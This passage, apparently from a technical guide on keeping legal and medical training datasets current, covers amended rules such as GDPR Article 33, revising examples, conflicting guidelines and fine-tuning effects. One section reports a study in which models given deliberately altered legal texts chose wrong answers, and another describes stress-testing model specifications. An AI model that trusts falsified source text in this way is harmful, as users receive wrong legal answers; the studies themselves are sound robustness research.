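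The test also covers only the replacement of whole documents. The Digital Omnibus would change a few words in Article 33 but keep the GDPR's title and number, so there would be no new document to detect. Entries in the test's legal records were missing at random, whereas real gaps are likely to cluster among recent amendments and badly organised publishers. Shah and colleagues tried a second version of the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but its answer key failed their quality checks, and they draw no conclusions from it.

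The test was easier in one respect than work in a training-data pipeline, because the reviewers always had the newer document, which someone in a pipeline would first have to find.

### Checking dates in practice

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Store the four dates for each provision, a link to whatever replaced it, and the date of the last check against an official source.
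2. Store the date that each example concerns, and state it in the question wherever the answer depends on it.
3. Before searching, exclude every version that doesn't govern events on that date.
4. Have a program compare each finished example with the stored dates. It should reject an answer about a breach discovered in 2017 that relies on Article 33, and an answer that relies on the Digital Omnibus, which has no date of entry into force.
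5. For the examples that pass, look for newer texts on the official register or the guideline publisher's website, starting with the records that nobody has checked recently.
6. Give the reviewer model both texts, tell it that the record may omit replacements, and ask it to choose a reason from a fixed list. The list should include a conflict between the record and the texts.
7. Confirm each objection at the official source before removing the example.

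The lookup comes before the reviewer because it is exact wherever the record is correct, and the reviewer adds little in those cases. The warning in step 6 should appear only where it is true, because for a code whose publisher maintains a complete history, it would only bring back the false alarms. If a newer text disagrees with the cited one but doesn't replace it, dates alone aren't enough to decide which to follow.

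Before relying on a reviewer, a developer can repeat the test on their own collection. The test needs a few dozen known replacements, half of them deleted from a copy of the record, and some correct answers about earlier dates. Shah and colleagues have released their program, which needs about 1,200 model calls to test one reviewer under all the conditions. If a reviewer still misses most of the deleted replacements after the warning, as Gemma did, it adds almost nothing to the lookup, and the developer's effort is better spent completing the record.

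## Revising the examples when a rule changes

When a newer text replaces a source, only some of the examples made from that source become wrong. It is usually better to revise those than to regenerate the whole set, which would discard good examples and any corrections experts made. A developer can find the affected examples by identifying the provisions that changed and using the provenance records to look up the examples that depend on them.

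### Comparing the two versions

*VersionRAG* (2025), which describes a search system for documents with several versions, explains why finding changes is harder for law than for software. The Acts in its collection come without a list of changes, so a program has to compare two long texts, and a typical amendment only redefines a term or inserts a subsection. If a developer has stored one record per provision, a program can match old and new records by identifier and flag every pair whose text differs. It should also match records by wording, because an inserted article can renumber the ones after it.

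An amendment can change a rule's wording without changing the rule. This was the case for 44% of the questions that cited an amended section in the Thai test set of Akarajaradwong and colleagues. The developer can keep such examples and update the version and any stored quotation. A language model can do the first sorting, but if it wrongly labels a change as "wording only", the outdated examples stay in the dataset. A lawyer should therefore read the changes with that label first.

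Working from the amending law also helps. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a system that starts from an amendment and follows stored links to every version the amendment created or ended. A text search for the amendment's number can miss some of these versions, because an amended provision need not mention the law that amended it. If this list of versions differs from the one produced by comparing texts, one of them is incomplete.

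Guidelines are harder to compare because a new edition may rewrite every paragraph. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read an old and a new edition and list each substantive change, with supporting passages from both. In a second pass, GPT-5 checked whether each edition supported the recommendation attributed to it, whether both recommendations concerned the same clinical question, and whether the difference mattered clinically. This left 1,709 of 1,849 changes, from 308 pairs of editions.

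The team told GPT-5 to leave out doubtful changes, which suits a test set. Someone maintaining a dataset should include them, since every missed change leaves wrong examples in place. The team also cut each document at 120,000 characters, as the Brazilian project did. If a new edition is longer and a recommendation falls past the cut, the publisher could appear to have withdrawn it.

### Finding the affected examples

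Suppose legislators changed only the time limit in Article 33(1) of the GDPR, from 72 to 96 hours. The provenance records identify the examples generated from that paragraph, but other examples may depend on it too. A hospital manual might require staff to report breaches "within the period set by Article 33", and a generator working from the manual may have filled in "72 hours" from memory. The record for that example names only the manual, so a search for examples generated from Article 33(1) would miss it.

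Changes to definitions cause the same problem. If an amendment narrowed the meaning of "personal data breach" in Article 4, answers about Article 33 could become wrong even though its text stayed the same. The developer therefore has to find everything that cites or relies on the changed provision. For Korean rules, a program could do this by following the links in Ju and Lee's citation network in reverse. Searching all answers for "72 hours" and "three days" is a quick second check.

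Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, automated this step for datasets in which a written rule gives each record a label, such as "suspicious" for a bank transfer. When the rule changes, a program works out which conditions differ and sorts the records into three groups. Stable records keep their labels, affected records get new labels from the new rule, and a person decides the ambiguous ones. If the rule's threshold drops from 5,000 to 3,000, for example, only the labels of transfers between those amounts can change. In tests, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the records and found 94.6% of the affected ones. An average update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining.

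Those records had labels but no prose, which makes them easier to revise than examples for a language model. A firm that reports a breach after 120 hours without giving reasons violates both the old limit and the new one, so the verdict stays the same, but an explanation that cites the old 72-hour limit would be wrong. The developer will therefore have to revise more examples than those whose verdicts change. Even at Lamaakal's catch rate, 27 of every 500 affected examples would remain outdated.

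### Withdrawing, dating or regenerating

For the change from 72 to 96 hours, the decisions might look like this:

| Example | Decision |
|---|---|
| "How long do we have to report a breach?" | Regenerate the answer from the new text |
| "We discovered a breach on 3 March 2026. How long did we have to report it?" | Keep it, and store the date the old limit ended |
| "Must we keep a record of a breach we don't report?" | Keep it, and update the version in the record |
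| A true-or-false pair in which the false statement gives the limit as 96 hours | Withdraw it, because the false statement is now true |
| A scenario in which a firm reports after 80 hours without giving reasons, with no date | Add a date before the change, or regenerate the verdict and explanation |

Adding a date to the old examples takes the least work and keeps them useful. Models tested on Chinese legal cases tended to apply the new code to old events, and examples from both periods may teach a model to check the date first. In medicine, where older versions seldom matter, withdrawing the old examples is usually better.

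Whatever the decision, the developer should archive the old answers instead of deleting them. They are useful later for testing the model and for training it to prefer the new rule.

### How well models revise a recommendation

Regenerating an answer means asking a model to replace old guidance with new. Zeng and colleagues tested this with ChronoEvo, a benchmark that uses their 1,709 changes. Each of 14 models received the clinical topic, the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the direction of the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. Six of the models scored as follows.

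| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The last column comes closest to measuring completeness. If the best model revised 500 training examples at these rates, about 110 would be incomplete and 42 would be clinically wrong.

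Qwen3-4B commonly dropped a qualifier, gave the wrong strength or certainty, named the wrong group of patients, or made only part of a revision. Outdated guidance survived in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% did not fully incorporate the new text, so most failures came from mishandling that text. Old content survived most often when the guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%), compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. The model was also less likely to convey longer recommendations intact, which is a reason to revise one recommendation at a time.

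Two surgeons independently checked 300 answers, including some extra ones from difficult categories, without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the change and 52.0% incorporated it fully. GPT-5 had judged that 57.3% incorporated it fully, so it was somewhat lenient. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically incorrect, compared with one of the 156 complete answers. Rejecting every incomplete answer would therefore have removed nearly all the clinically incorrect ones, but also 83 that were clinically correct.

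Telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation helped a little. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new evidence rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

ChronoEvo tested answers rather than training examples, so we can only infer how its results apply to data generation. The tasks are similar, since a developer who asks a model to correct an old answer also supplies old guidance and new text. The benchmark may be harsher because its prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may have encouraged models to leave out qualifiers. On the other hand, the models received the relevant passages and didn't have to find them.

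The study never gave a model the new evidence without the old recommendation, so it didn't test whether hiding the old answer would help. Hiding it does remove one source of outdated content, though. A sensible approach is to regenerate the answer from the new provision alone, then have a reviewer compare it with the old and new versions, using a list of what changed: the patients covered, the dose, the threshold, the strength and any exception.

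### Building new examples around a model's mistakes

A developer can also start from the model's current answers instead of the old guideline. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, did this with guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. They prompted the model they planned to train, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether a current recommendation was correct. If the model rejected it, they prompted it for an alternative and an explanation of the difference. They call the recommendation, the alternative and the difference together an update event.

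This avoids using examples on recommendations that already match the model's beliefs. But the alternative is only one of those beliefs, and it may come from an earlier guideline, another country's practice or no source at all. The prompts that turn update events into questions label it the "outdated standard", so a finished explanation could include the claim that doctors once followed advice that no guideline ever gave. A developer who reuses the prompts should call it "a common mistake" unless someone has found it in an earlier edition of the guideline.

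The extraction prompt also excludes differences in wording such as "should" versus "must". That would leave out many changes in the strength of a recommendation, the category in which ChronoEvo found that outdated content persisted most often.

Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the events into four formats:

- Short-answer questions present one patient and ask for the recommended management, with reasons.
- Multiple-select questions present one patient and at least five options, of which one to four are correct.
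- Fill-in-the-blank questions leave out the drug, threshold or decision that changed.
- Extended matching questions present two or more patients with a shared list of options, and the model has to match each patient to the right one.

For Article 33, the shared options might be to tell nobody, tell the regulator, or tell both the regulator and the customers. The cases could be a lost encrypted laptop, a leaked mailing list that poses some risk, and stolen patient files that pose a high risk.

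After each round of generation, clinical experts reviewed 10% of the items and the team revised its prompts. In the final audit, 94.8% of the reviewed items passed, and the team corrected or removed those that failed. If the unreviewed items failed at the same rate, each set of 2,530 would still contain about 118 faulty items.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on each format separately and tested it on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases they built from an American cancer registry. In each case, the model has to work out a missing part of the patient's cancer stage. The table's last column shows a further test in which the single-patient formats had 6,882 items, the number of times the matching questions present a patient.

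| Training format | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | Correct stage with 6,882 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | – |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | – |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 63.4% |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 62.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 62.2% |

Matching questions still scored higher than short answers after this adjustment, but the lead shrank to 1.4 points. When the team grouped unrelated patients in the same question, the score fell to 62.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to tell similar cases apart.

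It is less clear that the model replaced old rules with new ones. Going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only 2.5% of the cases, about 50. Accuracy on these rose from 56% to 62%, or three more correct cases. Most of the overall gain came from better staging in general. The test may contain so few cases that depend on a changed rule because the registry data end in 2023 and the team discarded items whose text, written to current guidelines, conflicted with the recorded stage.

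The paper reports a similar gain for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.0% to 65.2%, but this only weakly confirms the result. Llama's SEER-Bench scores are exactly 0.4 points above Qwen's on both measures, for the untrained model and all eight updating methods. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to differ by the same amount every time, and the paper doesn't explain why these do. Another team should repeat the format comparison before a developer relies on it.

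### Why old test sets mislead

Developers can misjudge whether an update improved a model if they use an old test set. Huang and colleagues also tested their models on two parts of MedGUIDE, a set of questions based on 2024 NCCN guidelines. Experts found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still agreed with current guidance, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions did.

| Training format | Liver cancer questions | Lung cancer questions |
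|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 32.7% |
| Extended matching | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| Short answer | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Multiple select | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Fill in the blank | 66.4% | 28.7% |

Every version of Qwen3-4B trained on current guidance did worse than the original on the lung questions. One of them describes a patient with untreated metastatic lung cancer and a HER2 mutation. The old key accepts only "systemic therapy", while the current guideline offers the targeted drug zongertinib as an alternative first treatment. A model that has learned this loses a point. (In the Llama results, the fill-in-the-blank model appears to improve, from 36.4% to 42.4%. Every other Llama score on these questions is exactly 3.7 points above Qwen's, so 42.4 may be a misprint for 32.4.)

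Outdated answers can't explain the whole result, though. A model that followed current guidance perfectly would still score 43.8%, because that share of the answer key is still correct. The model trained on matching questions scored 23.2%, so it must have missed at least 47% of the questions whose answers haven't changed. The drop in its score could reflect successful updating, forgetting or both.

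The developer can treat test questions like training examples, linking each one to its provision and correcting the answers that changed. If the developer also reports scores for the changed and unchanged questions separately, a lower score on the unchanged questions indicates a real decline in the model's performance.

### When the model has already learned the old rule

Correcting the dataset doesn't correct a model already trained on it. The developer can return to the checkpoint from before that training and train it on the revised examples. This removes what the old examples taught, but not what the model learned about the old rule in pre-training. Training the existing model further on the revised examples takes less computation, but the model retains more of the old rule.

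Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both, probably because nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was wrong. The same gap affects the update events described above, because a model that accepts a new recommendation when asked about it may still give the old one unprompted.

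Old answers can also persist or come back after fine-tuning. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on new facts, but it still gave the old answer to between 3.6% and 9.8% of reworded questions, depending on the test set. After later training on other facts, old answers reappeared in 17% of cases for Qwen and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. The team's method trains the model to prefer the new answer over the old one and adjusts the training so that later updates do less to disturb what it learned. With both parts, the old answer remained in at most 2.2% of cases and reappeared in 7.7% for Qwen and 3.7% for Llama.

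The archived answers can supply the old half of such pairs. In legal examples, each prompt needs a date, or the model may learn to reject 72 hours as the answer even for a breach that happened when 72 hours was the limit. Some examples should also correct the old rule explicitly, such as by answering "Is the limit still 72 hours?" with "No, it is now 96."

Successive updates can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they trained each fact as one sentence in two fixed formats, the model then answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. A further experiment showed that the improvement came from varying the later examples, not the earlier ones.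 A developer who adds only one sentence for each amendment may therefore weaken the model's knowledge of rules that the original dataset taught well.

Unchanged rules need testing too. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts left out of the training set fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts, but held steady when it trained only on facts it already knew.

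After the change from 72 to 96 hours, a test of the updated model should include all four kinds of question below.

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| How long do we have to report a breach we discovered today? | 96 hours, where feasible | The model hasn't learned the new limit |
| Is it true that we have 72 hours to report a breach we discovered today? | No, 96 | It still accepts the old limit |
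| We discovered a breach in March 2026. What was the limit? | 72 hours, where feasible | It applies the new limit to old events |
| Must we document a breach that is too minor to report? | Yes | The update may have damaged an unchanged rule |

The developer should also ask the same questions before the update. If the model already got the last question wrong, the update didn't cause the error.

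## Deciding what to do when sources conflict

Dates can settle a conflict between two versions of one document, but sources also disagree when neither has replaced the other. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from 87 guideline documents. An audit of its answers found 16 cases in which two passages from the collection gave conflicting advice. In one World Health Organization (WHO) document, active labour starts when the cervix has dilated to 4 cm, while in another it starts at 5 cm.

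If a developer generates examples from these documents one at a time, one answer will be "4 cm" and another "5 cm". Each is faithful to its own source, so both pass any check against the source text, and the trained model may give either answer. A program that removes near-duplicate questions could delete one of them, which would settle the conflict by accident. It is better to group similar questions from all the sources first and compare their answers.

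### Real and apparent conflicts

Many conflicts disappear once an example states a missing condition. Under WHO's guidance on emergency contraception, a woman who vomits within two hours of taking progestin-only or combined pills should take another dose. For ulipristal, the limit is three hours. Examples that give these limits without naming the drug only appear to conflict. But Ren also found a midwives' handbook that gives three hours for combined pills, and naming the drug doesn't resolve that conflict.

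*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) gives a clearer example of a real conflict. Two guidelines published in 2023 contradict each other on the use of empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, in patients with the same level of kidney function.

| Source of the conflict | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A child can consent to an online service's use of personal data at 13 in the UK and at 16 in Germany | The country |
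| Population or product | Two hours for one emergency pill, three for another | The name of the drug |
| Date | Active labour starts at 4 cm or 5 cm | WHO adopted 5 cm in 2018 |
| Authority | A government strategy describes a duty that no enacted law contains | The law |
| Incompatible advice | The two empagliflozin guidelines | Nothing in the texts |

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 458 web search queries by a similar scheme and sets out how a model should respond to each type. The model should combine compatible answers, present contested views neutrally, prefer recent information to outdated information, and disregard false sources. Short extracts can also create apparent conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, search snippets about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events in the company's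 history. A developer should therefore read whole provisions before recording a conflict.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* that Cattan and colleagues raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points when they told the model which type of conflict it faced. Models often misidentify the type on their own. On 406 of the same queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type 70.0% of the time, and eleven "decision models", which choose among fixed options instead of writing text, did so between 50.0% and 67.0% of the time.

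In a version of the test where an early question was whether all the answers could be correct, a decision model called Jev 1.13 wrongly labelled 89 of 102 contested topics as compatible. A developer who left the sorting to such a model would hide most of the real disputes. An expert can do it instead with modest effort, since each conflict needs only one label however many examples it affects.

### Finding conflicts with a logic solver

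Someone has to find the conflicts before an expert can label them. Xie and Du automated the search for 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes empagliflozin. Separate societies for diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease and geriatrics wrote these guidelines, and many patients have several of the conditions. The process has five steps:

1. A program extracts drug recommendations that name both a group of patients and an action, and groups similar ones together.
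2. A language model matches the diseases, drugs and measurements to standard medical codes.
3. It turns them into conditions that a program can test, such as "has type 2 diabetes" or "eGFR below 45" (eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood).
4. It combines the conditions into rules and gives each rule an action from a fixed list, such as recommend, consider, avoid or contraindicate.
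5. A logic solver called Z3 compares the conditions of each pair of rules, and a program compares their actions.

To check whether rule A covers only patients whom rule B also covers, Z3 searches for a possible patient who meets A's condition but not B's. If none can exist, A's group lies inside B's. If the reverse is also true, the groups are identical. If some patient could meet both conditions but neither group contains the other, the groups overlap. Rules with different actions then fall into three types.

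| Type | Patients covered | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same group | Continue or stop an SGLT2 inhibitor when eGFR is below 15 or the patient is on dialysis | 37 |
| Implication | One group inside the other | Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30; avoid it below 45 | 115 |
| Local | Overlapping groups | Recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease; contraindicate it for symptomatic low blood pressure | 2,442 |

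Another 73 pairs were redundant, giving the same advice to the same patients or to a subgroup of them.

Local conflicts make up 94% of the conflicting pairs in these counts (the abstract gives 90.6%). But there are far fewer disputes than pairs. Fifty recommendations and fifty contraindications for one drug can produce 2,500 pairs, and doctors normally treat a contraindication as an exception to a recommendation. The metformin rules hardly conflict either, since a patient with an eGFR of 25 shouldn't take the drug under either rule. The 37 intrinsic pairs are the best place for an expert to start, although some may come from guidelines of different ages. Older guidelines tend to exclude patients below an eGFR of 30, while newer ones have lowered the limit to 25 or 20.

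The local conflicts are still useful for generating examples because they show which combinations of illnesses a generator needs both guidelines for. A patient with diabetes, kidney disease and low blood pressure makes a good scenario.

The translation into rules was the weak point. An expert audited 565 rules and judged 80.1% of them correct. In 63 of the 111 errors, the rule had lost its context, as when a recommendation came from a section on type 2 diabetes but the rule didn't mention diabetes. Such a rule covers too many patients, so it conflicts with advice meant for other patients. Xie and Du corrected these errors before counting the conflicts. A generator that receives a paragraph without its heading can make the same mistake.

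On a test set of 226 pairs, the uncorrected pipeline found 90% of the 97 conflicts, with an F1 score of 0.861. GPT-5 found 19% and scored 0.298, although three-quarters of the conflicts it reported were real. The comparison favours the pipeline, because Xie and Du drew the test pairs from its output and had experts correct them. The test was therefore unlikely to include conflicts the pipeline had never proposed.

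### A registry of known disputes

When experts already know the disputes, a developer can list them. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), with a registry that covers four subjects: graded exercise therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against graded exercise and against CBT as a primary treatment. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, reported a short-term benefit from CBT. The two bodies had appraised the same clinical trial, PACE, differently.

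The two documents conflict less than they seem to. IQWiG's report describes the evidence, while NICE's guideline recommends what to do, and a treatment can have some short-term benefit without being worth recommending. But IQWiG and NICE do disagree about how to interpret the trial.

The registry records each source's position on each subject. When a question contains a trigger phrase, including everyday wording such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS", a program compares the positions of the sources the search found. It then adds an instruction to attribute both views if they differ, or a note that there is a consensus if they agree. The language model therefore doesn't have to detect the conflict itself. An expert can edit the registry as a plain text file, and a developer could use the same file to add instructions to a generator's prompt.

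The evaluation gives only weak evidence that this improves answers. On questions about conflicts, a small reviewer model scored the system at 92.5% and Grok-4.20, the same underlying model without the guidelines, at 87.6%. But three medical graduate students who rated 50 question-answer pairs scored Grok-4.20 at 94.1% and the full system at 93.6%. When Chen removed the IQWiG report, which left only one side of the treatment disputes, the conflict score fell by just 1.8 points, so it may be a poor measure of whether an answer presents both sides.

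Registry entries also need checking. In one published case, a patient has no cognitive impairment, and the system treats that symptom as mandatory under the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 criteria. Those criteria require either cognitive impairment or orthostatic intolerance (symptoms that worsen on standing), so the patient could still meet them.

### Acts that change other acts

Official legal databases already record many of the links between documents. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, to build 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of acts. The questions cover seven relations: one act may repeal another, implicitly repeal it, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application.

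These labels help a developer decide what to give the generator. After a full repeal, only one act governs new events. If one act completes another, both apply, and an apparent conflict between them usually comes from reading one without the other. If one act corrects another, the generator needs the corrected wording.

Models answered the questions without the acts, with the original texts, and with texts that another model had altered to point towards a wrong answer. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relation between the acts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

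| Model | No texts | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so three of these models did worse than chance with the altered texts, even though the prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material. Gemini must have changed many answers that it got right from memory.

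The evidence that larger models give way to false authority more easily is thin, although Molfetta and colleagues conclude that they do. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B scored almost the same on altered texts (13.7% and 13.4%), and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B. Llama resisted the altered texts best, but it also gained the least from the true ones, so it may rely less on its prompt.

A model that treats its prompt as accurate will produce errors from altered documents, as it does from outdated ones, so it can't also serve as a check on its source text. The developer has to compare each copy of an act with the official text to find damage or falsification.

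### When a specification's principles conflict

One document can also contain conflicting instructions, especially if it consists of broad principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

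Twelve models answered each request. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. The answers differed widely on more than 70,000 requests.

The team then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three reviewer models voting on whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% on requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% on those with the most.

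If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. The team traced some of these cases to a conflict between the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on risky information. Other cases showed that the specification lacked detail. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested safer forms of protection, but the specification didn't distinguish these answers from plain refusals, so all of them passed.

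The reviewers disagreed too, with a kappa of 0.42. One answer gave a parent a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because of the omissions. A developer who used only one of these reviewers would in effect adopt that reviewer's interpretation as the policy.

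Models also differ in training and ability, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a specification has a gap. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of cases. OpenAI has since reorganised its specification, so some of these conflicts may be gone. The method is still useful to a developer who is about to generate a dataset. The developer can have several models answer difficult requests with the specification in their context, then send the cases where the answers differ to whoever maintains the text.

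### Five ways to write up a conflict

Developers can handle a known conflict in several ways in the training examples, and the table applies five of them to the dispute over CBT. NICE does allow CBT for patients who want help managing their symptoms, so a complete answer has to include that.

| Approach | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by authority | Should I refer a patient with ME/CFS for CBT? | Not as a primary treatment or a cure. You can offer it to patients who want support in managing their symptoms. |
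| Name the jurisdiction | I'm a GP in England. Should I refer a patient with ME/CFS for CBT? | NICE advises against it as a primary treatment or a cure. You can offer it to patients who want support in managing their symptoms. |
| Attribute each view | Should I refer a patient with ME/CFS for CBT? | NICE advises against CBT as a primary treatment but allows it as support in managing symptoms. IQWiG, in Germany, reported a short-term benefit. |
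| Report the disagreement | Should I refer a patient with ME/CFS for CBT? | Experts disagree about how well it works. NICE and IQWiG appraised the same trial differently: IQWiG reported a short-term benefit, while NICE advises against CBT as a primary treatment. NICE does allow it as support in managing symptoms. |
| Exclude the case | None | None |

**Ranking by authority** gives the shortest answer and works well where the law ranks the sources. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a search system that uses this method on 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. The system measures how far each passage is from the question in meaning, then multiplies that distance by 0.6 for enacted laws and by 0.8 for proposed ones. An enacted law at a distance of 0.7 drops to 0.42, so it outranks a strategy paper at 0.5. No such order exists between two medical societies,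 so ranking one above the other builds the developer's preference into the model without telling the user that there was a choice.

**Naming the jurisdiction** takes one phrase and resolves most conflicts between national rules. It can't resolve a dispute within one country, and the developer needs a suitable source for each country named. For example, a question from a German doctor needs a German guideline, and IQWiG's report is not one. Many users won't say where they are, so some examples should leave out the country and have the response ask for it or state which country's rule it gives.

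**Attributing each view** makes every claim easy to check against its source. But the answer is longer, and a midwife who needs to know whether to repeat a dose gets two numbers without being told which to follow. The developer also needs passages from both sides. On questions comparing jurisdictions, Ford and colleagues measured high faithfulness (0.88 out of 1) but lower relevance (0.75), partly because the search sometimes found passages from only one side. When asked to compare Egypt's and India's AI strategies, the system replied that its sources had no specific information about India's, and the answer scored zero for relevance. A developer who filtered examples by that score would throw away honest answers like this one.

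**Reporting the disagreement** includes explaining the reason for it, which helps a user judge which view fits their case. Someone has to establish that reason, because a generator may invent one. If the dataset contains only disputed questions, the model may also learn to report disagreement where there is none. The training set therefore also needs plainly answered questions on nearby subjects where the guidelines agree. Chen's test questions include some of this kind, such as how to pace activity.

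**Excluding the case** avoids teaching the model something wrong, but users will still ask about it, and the model will answer from whatever it learned earlier. Exclusion makes most sense as a temporary measure while an expert looks into the conflict.

Adding the missing country, date or patient group usually resolves an apparent conflict. When the conflict is real, the best default is to attribute both views and, if an expert can confirm why the sources disagree, explain the reason. Urgent clinical questions are an exception because the user needs one instruction, so a clinician should choose the protocol and the answer should name it.

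### Following a guideline and giving good care

Even where sources agree, their advice may be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines and too little on what happened to real patients. Guidelines aren't binding, they simplify treatment to make it easier to follow, and they can take years to write. Doctors follow them only about 55% to 60% of the time, according to estimates from large studies. Kaul and Khurshid accept that doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because of outdated training or lack of knowledge.

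One case is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles who had trouble keeping up with her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and she was taking another, furosemide, to treat it. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites guidelines, recommended a higher dose of furosemide and two additional drugs, and described its answer as guideline-directed.

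A second case shows that checks against a source can approve a wrong answer. A patient's repeated pancreatitis cleared up after treatment with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug whose official label doesn't cover that use. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and ran two automatic checks based on the label. Both approved the answer that the drug would be ineffective. Once the model also had the published case report, it chose the right answer, that the drug was effective but with low certainty.

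Each case concerns one patient, so neither shows that the guideline or the label gives poor advice in general. But they do show why a dataset should record fidelity and correctness, which the two oncologists also judged separately, in different fields. Judging correctness takes clinical experience and evidence from outside the source, such as trials and treatment outcomes.

If a clinician considers a faithful example harmful, it needs a better source or should be left out, because making it more faithful won't help. The wording of the prompt also affects whether a reviewer can verify the answer. A reviewer can check the answer to "What does the NICE guideline recommend for this condition?" against the guideline, but the answer to "What should this patient take?" also depends on the patient's other illnesses, medicines and wishes.

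## What training on the examples does to a model

Developers usually judge a generated dataset by training a model on it and testing the model. A higher score means the training helped with the test, but the model may have learned the rules, a better way of setting out its answers or the generator's mistakes. The Brazilian, German, MeditronFO and financial regulation projects all report higher scores after training. None of them compared a model trained on faithful examples with one trained on unfaithful versions of the same examples, which would show how much faithfulness matters.

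### What the Brazilian model learned

Abonizio and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on their generated documents, then tested it on 890 true-or-false statements and 445 open questions about 89 held-out guidelines. These guidelines were held out only in the sense that the team made no question-answer pairs or training statements from them. The model still read 80 paraphrases and articles about each one, three times. The tests therefore measure whether a model can answer questions about guidelines it has read in another form, not unseen ones.

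| Training | True-or-false statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 27.9% |
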